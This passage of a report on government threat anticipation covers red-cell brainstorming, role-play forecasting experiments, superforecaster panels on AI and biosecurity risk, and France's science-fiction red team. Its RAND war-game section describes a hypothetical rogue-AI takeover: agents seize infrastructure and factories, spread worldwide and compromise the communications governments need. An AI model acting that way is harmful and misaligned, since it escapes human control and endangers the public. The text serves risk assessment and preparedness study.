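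Meltzer described the conversation in more detail to Marisa Katz of The New Republic. He would propose the craziest attack he could think of, a Secret Service officer would move it to a weaker spot, and the chemist would object that the chosen chemical disperses in air. The specialists quickly checked each plot and made it more feasible, but nobody in Meltzer's account asked whether any terrorist was likely to try it.

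Katz's article collects several objections on that point. Fawaz Gerges, who had interviewed convicted militants, found little strategic sophistication among them. One of the men behind the assassination of the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat told him that the plot was amateurish and its success a miracle. Marc Sageman, who studied terrorist networks, turned down invitations to such exercises because he thought the participants had overactive imaginations. Steve Simon, formerly of the National Security Council, compared the sessions to Rorschach tests, in which people project their own fears onto an inkblot. When DHS produced a paper on how terrorists might exploit a hurricane, the security expert Bruce Schneier dismissed it in *Terrorists and Hurricanes* (2005), classing it among "movie-plot threats".

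Participants were more enthusiastic. The novelist Brad Thor called the programme the most aggressive and forward-thinking he had seen, according to Roll Call's *How Creative Thinking Could Help Prevent the Next 9/11* (2016). But people who enjoy a brainstorming session are poor judges of its value. Neither Meltzer nor Katz names a defence that changed because of a session, though any such change could easily be secret.

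Gerges's objection may be weaker for AI than it was for al-Qaeda. The DHS groups probably overestimated terrorists by giving them a chemist who could correct their mistakes. A capable AI model could do some of the chemist's job for a real amateur, which would make actual plots more like the ones the groups imagined. The uplift estimates in the previous section could help show how large this effect is.

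### Acting a part compared with thinking about it

Meltzer's group imagined what terrorists would do. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, ran a series of experiments on whether imagining is enough to predict what an adversary will do.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared three ways of forecasting decisions in eight real conflicts, with the names disguised. In one, Syria had dammed the Euphrates in 1975 and Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam. Each conflict came with a list of three to six possible decisions, one of which matched what had happened. Some students read the description and chose the decision they thought most likely, as did 23 game theorists, who specialise in the mathematics of strategic choice. Other students played the people involved and acted out their interactions,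 and the group's decision counted as its forecast. Green discarded answers from anyone who recognised the real case.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Students acting the roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football pay dispute | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker selling through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
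| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Company deciding on new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Euphrates water dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

The role-players did better than the game theorists in every conflict. But when Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to predict the results, the typical guess was that the game theorists would be right 50% of the time and the role-players 40%. Game theorists with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more experience.

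Repeating the role-play helped a lot. The most common outcome across all of Green's runs of each conflict was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct for three. To see why repetition helps, suppose that one run has a 60% chance of being right and that the errors split evenly between two wrong answers. The most common answer across ten independent runs will then be right about 89% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss.

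*Role Thinking*, a later experiment by Green and Armstrong, tested whether the other forecasters would have done better if they had tried to see the conflict from each party's point of view. It asked people to think through how each party would see the situation before making a forecast. Across nine conflicts, 27 postgraduates at a naval school were right 31% of the time and 103 second-year students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups acting out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. This is probably because a conflict develops through a series of responses, and one person can't follow the whole series in their head, however hard they try to sympathise with each side.

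#### How much weight can these results bear?

Green accepts that eight or nine conflicts is a small sample, and there is no way to show that they are typical. Most were business or pay disputes. He also compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, when it was easier to know what belonged on them. A government looking ahead would have to write its own list, which might not include the right answer.

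Critics of the first study suggested that Green had picked conflicts unsuited to game theory. He added three of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists scored 39% on the new cases, compared with 26% on the old ones, but the role-players scored 63%. There was no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so the experiments tested their expertise more than their mathematics. Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing Game Theory* that the biases in the original design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. Still, Green found no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's, so someone with no stake in the method should test the result.

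A good forecast helps only if decision-makers heed it. *Role Playing* (2020) describes how senior American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam and concluded that a limited campaign would fail. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed.

#### What this means for cells that write memos

A cell that writes a memo on how an enemy sees the world is doing what Green and Armstrong call role thinking. Role thinking may fail even when the person doing it knows the enemy well. Michael Scheuer, who had run the CIA's unit on Osama bin Laden, used to give military audiences a mock al-Qaeda briefing in character. Katz observed in The New Republic that Scheuer's jihadist reasoned like a liberal American senator when he complained about American energy policy. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had people impersonate ISIS, and Zenko reported that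 commanders did not find the results very useful.

Such memos can still be useful. Green's participants chose from a list of options, and a memo can identify an option that isn't on the list. But if the memo also claims that the adversary *would* take that option, the evidence suggests giving the claim little more weight than a guess. A red cell could make better predictions with little extra effort by giving the scenario to several groups, each with people playing the attacker, the AI company and the government, and seeing how often the groups reach the same outcome.

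The 62% can't be carried over to scenarios where the adversary is an AI system. The students in Green's experiments were untrained, but they were people playing people, and nobody knows whether a person acting as a rogue AI would behave anything like one.

### RAND's AI crisis games

RAND, an American research organisation, has been running games about AI emergencies since 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency". Each game lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

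In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players must decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and seizing factories, for no known reason. The players must say what they would do differently.

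Fifty people took part over two months. The makeup of the groups varied a lot. The fourth run consisted of eleven current or former government officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

All four groups got stuck on who had launched the attack, because the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. Some measures made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Players also wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, but many doubted the government could do it.

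Repeating the game revealed differences between groups that a single run would not have shown. Only two groups discussed how the public would react, and members of both disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. All four proposed responses that depended on coordinating with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out an important flaw, that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they planned to use. Smith and colleagues don't say which group noticed this, and they made small changes to the scenario between runs, so readers can't tell whether officials and analysts saw different things because of who they were.

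Unlike in Green's experiments, every player in the game was on the American side, and nobody played China, the AI companies or the AI. The designers had also written both turns beforehand, so the agents spread regardless of what the players decided in the first turn. The game therefore can't show whether shutting down a data centre would have worked or how China would have answered a call for help. It also doesn't show how likely the scenario is. RAND's team chose to emphasise loss of control because of its potential size, but conceded that it is unclear how such a loss would happen.

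These games are best at exposing gaps in a government's preparations, as Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise with the hijacked Learjet did. Smith and colleagues consider their findings preliminary and want many more runs before judging which policies are best. They plan to repeat the scenario but give some players a capability the first groups lacked, such as a quick way to trace the attack. Comparing those games with the first four would start to show which of the capabilities that sound useful in a crisis actually change decisions.

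## What do superforecaster panels add, and how well have they foreseen AI?

RAND's games could not measure how likely a rogue AI is. Officials can get probability estimates from people with a record of accurate forecasts.

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy during one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. The company behind Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, added the others after they did very well on the site. In a big enough tournament some people will finish near the top by luck, but later research found that superforecasters stayed accurate for several years.

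Superforecasters' record covers a narrow kind of question. Typical examples in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) are whether a country will enter a recession within a year and whether an incumbent will win the next election. Experts word these questions so that nobody can dispute the answer afterwards. Threats from AI are messier and often further off, so skill at forecasting recessions and elections may not carry over to them.

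### Scoring and pooling

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

$$B=(p-o)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3%, and a group of experts at 8.6%. Their scores on that question are

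$$(0.023-1)^2\approx 0.95 \qquad\qquad (0.086-1)^2\approx 0.84$$

Both groups would have done far better by saying 50%.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

Forecasters cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if they state what they believe. But the score is a poor check on forecasts of rare disasters, as the same formula shows. Suppose the real chance of some AI disaster this year is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected penalty for the mistake is 0.009 squared, or about 0.00008, which is too small to notice over any realistic number of questions, yet a government would prepare quite differently for a risk ten times as large.

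Organisers usually pool a panel's answers by taking the median, the middle value. If five people say 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5%, while the average is about 16% because of the 60% answer. Pooling helps because individual errors partly cancel out, but the choice of forecasters still matters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* gives pooled scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, where lower is better. The drawback for threat assessment is that the median hides the 60% answer, and the person who gave it may know something the others don't.

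Pooled forecasts have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted. The exceptions included some highly consequential subjects, where the forecasts erred consistently in one direction.

### Judging other people's scenarios

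Scoring a forecast requires an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened, all written before the forecasters start. Forecasters don't improve their scores by pointing out a danger that the organisers forgot. Superforecaster panels therefore mostly evaluate scenarios, as Delphi panels do.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explained how he answered the institute's question about what share of American ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. He first examined the question's wording, including whether the official definition of a self-driving car might change. He then took the share in late 2024, 0.27%, as his base rate and expected it to double every year. That gave him forecasts of 2.2% for 2027, after three doublings, and 17.3% for 2030, after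 six. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%.

Mayland also ran a "pre-mortem", in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why. For example, Elon Musk might turn many existing cars into robotaxis at once, or an accident might set off a regulatory backlash. This generates scenarios on a small scale, but forecasters use them to adjust a number and usually don't develop them further.

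Conditional questions make more use of imagination. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. A conditional question tree joins several such questions. The outcome that officials care about, such as an AI-assisted epidemic, is at the top. The panel proposes earlier events that would make this outcome more or less likely, and perhaps still earlier events that would affect those. In doing so, the forecasters invent the steps of possible threat scenarios.

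Their probabilities then show which branches are worth watching. Take some invented figures. A panel sees a 20% chance that an AI model will be able to coach complete beginners through growing a virus within two years. It puts the risk of an epidemic at 1% if that happens and 0.2% if it doesn't, so the overall risk is

$$0.2\times 1\%+0.8\times 0.2\%=0.36\%$$

Someone also proposes asking whether a certain AI company will sell shares to the public. The panel gives this a 50% chance, and puts the epidemic risk at 0.38% if it happens and 0.34% if it doesn't. The overall risk is again 0.36%. News of the share sale would hardly change that estimate, so the panel can drop the question. Coaching beginners is a good indicator, because news about the beginners would nearly triple the estimate. The method is only a partial exception, because somebody still has to choose the outcome at the top of the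 tree, and the tree contains only the events its builders thought of.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to a post written with the institute, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Some accounts swap the two numbers, but the groups were so close in size that this doesn't affect the results.

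Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the two sides debated and forecast again. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions with answers in 2024 and 2030, and they also had an incentive to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

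The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

They think the most likely reason is that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely about distant dates, when no result would embarrass them. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. But those forecasts could also be consistent, because someone who thinks the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet should expect little harm by 2030 and perhaps a great deal by 2100. The paper also found that the same people overestimated how much AI risk everyone else was forecasting, which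 is harder to excuse.

Three months before the tournament began, two of its organisers and a co-author warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that such contests are "misaligned" with producing useful forecasts of existential risk. Their reasons were that feedback comes slowly and that few short-run events can stand in for the long run.

#### The first 38 answers

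By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved, on three standard tests of language models and at the olympiad:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
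| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. But the four results are not really separate tests, because the same improvement in language models lay behind them all, and anyone who misjudged it would have missed all four.

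Both groups made the opposite mistake with green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture.

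Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been around the third percentile of the tournament.

However, the individual forecasters did not beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the top sixth. There was still only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

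This is partly because of the questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule scores well on such questions until something changes, but threat assessments are meant to anticipate those changes. Extrapolating the trend is a more serious alternative, because it would also have given officials warning of steady progress.

Superforecasters were also cautious about AI outside this tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment that the researcher Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which people forecast scores on AI benchmarks. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

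In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had close to zero correlation with views on each of the long-term risks. A modest link could still exist, because a short list of questions measures skill imprecisely. For now, short-run accuracy gives officials little help in deciding whom to believe about the long run, since AI pessimists and optimists can each point to equally accurate forecasters who agree with them.

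### Two errors about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked panels about a more specific threat, that AI will help someone cause an epidemic. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had gained various abilities.

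The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments, as measured by the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect this before 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level in April 2025.

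The panel's forecasts about safeguards were more reassuring. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI models also had protections against misuse and screening were compulsory for customers who order synthetic DNA or RNA.

A later study found the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices minimal instructions and the materials for several laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict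 how many novices would complete all three within eight weeks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The 153 people were split almost evenly, so the actual percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it. With so few successes, a modest benefit from AI is still possible, but the results are far below the 27% that the typical forecaster expected.

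The virologists did worst despite knowing the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking, because the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant.

The two results are compatible because the virology test measures whether a model can correctly answer questions about what to do, while the trial measured whether a beginner could do it with the model's help. Mayland similarly compares self-driving cars to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. The biology panels underestimated how quickly models would gain the ability (the charging) and overestimated how quickly beginners could put it to use (the discharging). An assessor who had heard only about the test in 2025 would have raised the alarm, and one who had heard only about the trial would have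 been reassured.

Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of forecasts became much narrower, which had not happened after four months of argument in the Persuasion Tournament. The new data probably caused some of the narrowing, though seeing one another's forecasts may also have contributed.

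### A survey of AI enthusiasts

One possible way to correct for superforecasters' caution about AI is to ask people who follow the technology closely. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers and followers to forecast the coming year, and 421 did. The questions broadly followed the concerns behind the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI speeds up its own development. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, 73% of respondents had some experience in the field, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

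| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Ordinary computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
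| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, but four of the five were too low. Two of those missed only barely, while the hacking forecast was 20 points short. The comparison with the 2022 tournament is a little unfair to the superforecasters, who were forecasting three years ahead instead of one. The enthusiasts did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half and expected three times as much public concern as there was.

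They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is about the same as answering 50% each time.

Many of these forecasters doubted that AI would give non-experts meaningful help with weapons, but Epoch AI judges that it now does. That seems to contradict the laboratory trial, although OpenAI was rating what its models might make possible, and some of those models were newer than the ones in the trial. Neither result shows how much help a real attacker would get today.

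### LEAP and its moving targets

The largest continuing effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The institute surveys about 60 superforecasters, a sample of the public, and 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations. Because it asks new questions every month or so, the results can show how quickly forecasts go out of date.

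Some forecasts went out of date almost at once. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still badly wrong, but the jump was smaller than it sounds.

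The panel also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

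Superforecasters have been raising their expectations of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years before the experts do, so their caution about AI may turn out to have been limited to the early 2020s.

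#### Catastrophes, large and small

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked how likely an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, with no assumption about the speed of AI progress, the experts' figures are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

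These estimates are far below those of Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel, which gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe, since a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people and the Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion.

But LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought this 62% likely by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups put the chance of it happening by 2031, if it happens at all, at one in four, which implies an overall chance of about 16% to 18% by then. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21%, despite an earlier deadline and a much higher bar for deaths. Its scale also counted harms such as the collapse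 of democracy, which may explain some of the difference, but its percentages still look high beside LEAP's.

The forecasters most often expected the smaller disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. They ranked transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. A government that prepared only for malicious users would neglect infrastructure errors, which this panel considers a more likely cause.

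#### The Millennium Prize question

Forecasts like these depend heavily on how the organisers judge what happened. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts put the chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers. One expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all".

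AI helped to solve two Millennium Prize Problems within about 15 months. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that within 88 hours the agents had proved that the equations sometimes break down. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's AI.

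The answer for 2027 may still be "no". LEAP relies on the Clay Institute to report a solution, and the institute waits for journal publication and then two more years before it considers a prize. It had not offered one for Navier–Stokes by 3 December 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

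If the 2027 question resolves as "no", Mayland will score 0.0004 and the median expert 0.01, both excellent. If the same forecasts were scored on whether AI had helped to solve a problem by then, the scores would be 0.96 and 0.81. Mayland read the rules correctly and explained his reasoning, but an official who saw only the 2% would have concluded that AI was far from such a feat. A question about AI-caused cyberattacks would have the same fault if it could resolve as "yes" only after a government named the culprit.

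Another of LEAP's questions is ambiguous in a different way. It asks what percentage of panelists will say in 2030 that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, objected that expecting 30% of panelists to choose a scenario is not the same as giving it a 30% chance of happening.

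### Using a panel on AI threats

A government could reasonably put different questions to different people. To estimate how soon AI will be able to do something, it should start from the trend line and technical experts, and ask superforecasters to justify any departure from the trend. Superforecasters may be more useful for predicting what people will then do with the technology, since their record comes from politics and their forecasts were closest in the laboratory trial. That is only one trial, but it fits Nardo's observation in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that people known for predicting AI well foresaw capabilities by taking trend lines seriously, and have done worse on politics, economics and culture.

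Forecasts should be tied to indicators, so that officials know when to ask for new ones. The first biology panel put the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel several months after AI had done so, its median forecast for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. This suggests that officials shouldn't simply take the new risk from an old conditional forecast, though it doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, since the panels had different members.

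They should also see the spread of opinion along with the median. In that later survey, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. For probabilities below about 1%, a panel can help sort threats into rough orders of magnitude, but no record of accuracy supports finer distinctions.

Cost has limited how often governments can do this. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. AI forecasters may remove much of that obstacle, as they nearly tied with professionals in the contest Wilson (2026) describes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

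Panels could also contribute more ideas of their own than they do now. LEAP once asked its members to list the main weaknesses in AI's thinking and offered $200 prizes for the best answers. The organisers said a good way to win was to name an important weakness that few others would mention but many would accept on reflection. They planned to group the answers into themes and use those in a later forecasting question. A government could run the same contest for threats, then ask the panel to estimate how likely the winning entries are.

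## What do fiction writers contribute when governments hire them?

Some defence ministries ask professional storytellers to write scenarios, whereas forecasting panels mostly judge scenarios that other people have written. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon gathered Hollywood filmmakers, including the *Die Hard* screenwriter Steven de Souza, in a secure location for several days. Officials gave them declassified intelligence reports and asked for "left-field, off the wall ideas", according to Worldcrunch's *Why The World's Military Leaders Are Drafting Science Fiction Writers*.

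In 2018 the German military teamed up with literary scholars under Jürgen Wertheimer for Project Cassandra, which searched existing novels for shifts in public mood that might come before a conflict. Worldcrunch reports that officials can now predict conflicts five years ahead instead of one, but cites no scored forecasts. France instead hired a team of writers and kept it going for several years, so its programme shows most clearly what writers can and can't do for a government.

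### Red Team Défense

France's Red Team Défense brought together science-fiction authors, screenwriters and illustrators to imagine threats to the country between 2030 and 2060. The Defence Innovation Agency decided to create it in the summer of 2019, together with the armed forces staff, the procurement agency and the defence ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy. Université PSL in Paris recruited and coordinated the team. It had about ten members and first presented its work in December 2020, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

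That is a long way ahead, but military equipment lasts a long time. In *La Red Team Défense*, Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022) give the example of a nuclear missile submarine, which takes more than 20 years to develop and then patrols for about 30. A submarine that engineers began planning in 2022 will have to cope with the conflicts of the 2070s. All three authors worked for the university or the agency, so they were writing as insiders.

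The writers were the red team, and none of them had military experience. They could ask a purple team of academics whether an idea was realistic. The blue team came from the military. Université PSL's *A Final Season for Red Team Defense* reports that more than 50 scientists and other experts helped over three seasons.

Each scenario began with one or more hypotheses that the ministry had until then treated as unthinkable, and the writers worked out what would follow. Scientists briefed them on the relevant technology and politics, and soldiers explained how the forces operate. Each scenario had to cover overall strategy, the running of a campaign, and tactics, which are the three levels at which the military thinks. It also had to be plausible because, as Roussié and colleagues explain, officers who don't find a story believable spend the whole discussion arguing about whether it could happen.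 Designers then turned key moments into videos, illustrations and 3D models.

The experts tested whether each story was coherent. The programme deliberately did not consider how likely the stories were, because its purpose was to widen the range of futures that officers considered. It generated scenarios and left most of the evaluation to others.

"P-Nation", the scenario that opened the programme, shows how far the writers could follow a chain of consequences. In the 2030s, ecological disasters and spreading deserts displace millions of people. Governments implant chips in their citizens to track them, and some people refuse. Those who refuse join climate refugees at sea, where they build floating shantytowns that grow into a nation without territory. It survives by cyberpiracy, attacks on industrial sites and coastal raids, and the French forces have to work out how to fight it.

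Other scenarios started from a technology. In one, shields protect whole cities from very fast missiles, until a government tries to break through another's shield. In "The Space Rush", cheap access to the Moon and the asteroids leads to sabotage and then open conflict. "Facing the Hydra" describes a brain implant that instantly gives anyone military skills, so an entire population can become an army. AI isn't the main subject of any of these, although the writers were free to include autonomous lethal weapons.

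#### What the public can see

The ministry vetted the writers for weaknesses a foreign power might exploit, such as large debts, because they would handle confidential information. It published only a small fraction of their scenarios, after editors had removed anything too close to reality and replaced real people and places with invented ones. The public versions are therefore a poor basis for judging how useful the originals were. They may be tamer than the secret scenarios, or the secret scenarios may be just as fanciful and differ only in using real place names.

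#### What came next

The writers presented their last scenarios on 29 June 2023. In its innovation plan that year, the Ministère des Armées called this the end of an exploratory phase and promised a permanent format for 2024. The ministry also listed writing plausible scenarios among its intended uses for generative AI in the same plan.

The permanent format was a rather different programme called RADAR, which the procurement agency launched on 7 November 2024 with a one-day event at the headquarters of Radio France in Paris. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Anticipation stratégique* (2024), students, company directors, engineers and people from the arts would work through a ready-made crisis called "France Fiction 2034". They would identify present weaknesses and propose remedies, then hear what specialists thought of their ideas. Emmanuel Chiva started both programmes, the Red Team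 as head of the innovation agency and RADAR as head of procurement.

Authors and illustrators still take part, but alongside military experts and civilian decision-makers. RADAR's first book, *Menaces 2035* (2025), mixes fiction with scientific articles and interviews. Its subjects include new biological weapons, deliberate climate manipulation, and "informational secession", in which part of a society cuts itself off from the information everyone else shares.

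RADAR's shorter horizon is better suited to AI. A writer imagining AI in 2060 has to guess at decades of technical change, and the forecasters in the previous section struggled to predict three years ahead. Governments that want writers' help with AI threats should probably ask for stories set one to five years ahead and commission new ones often.

### British and American versions

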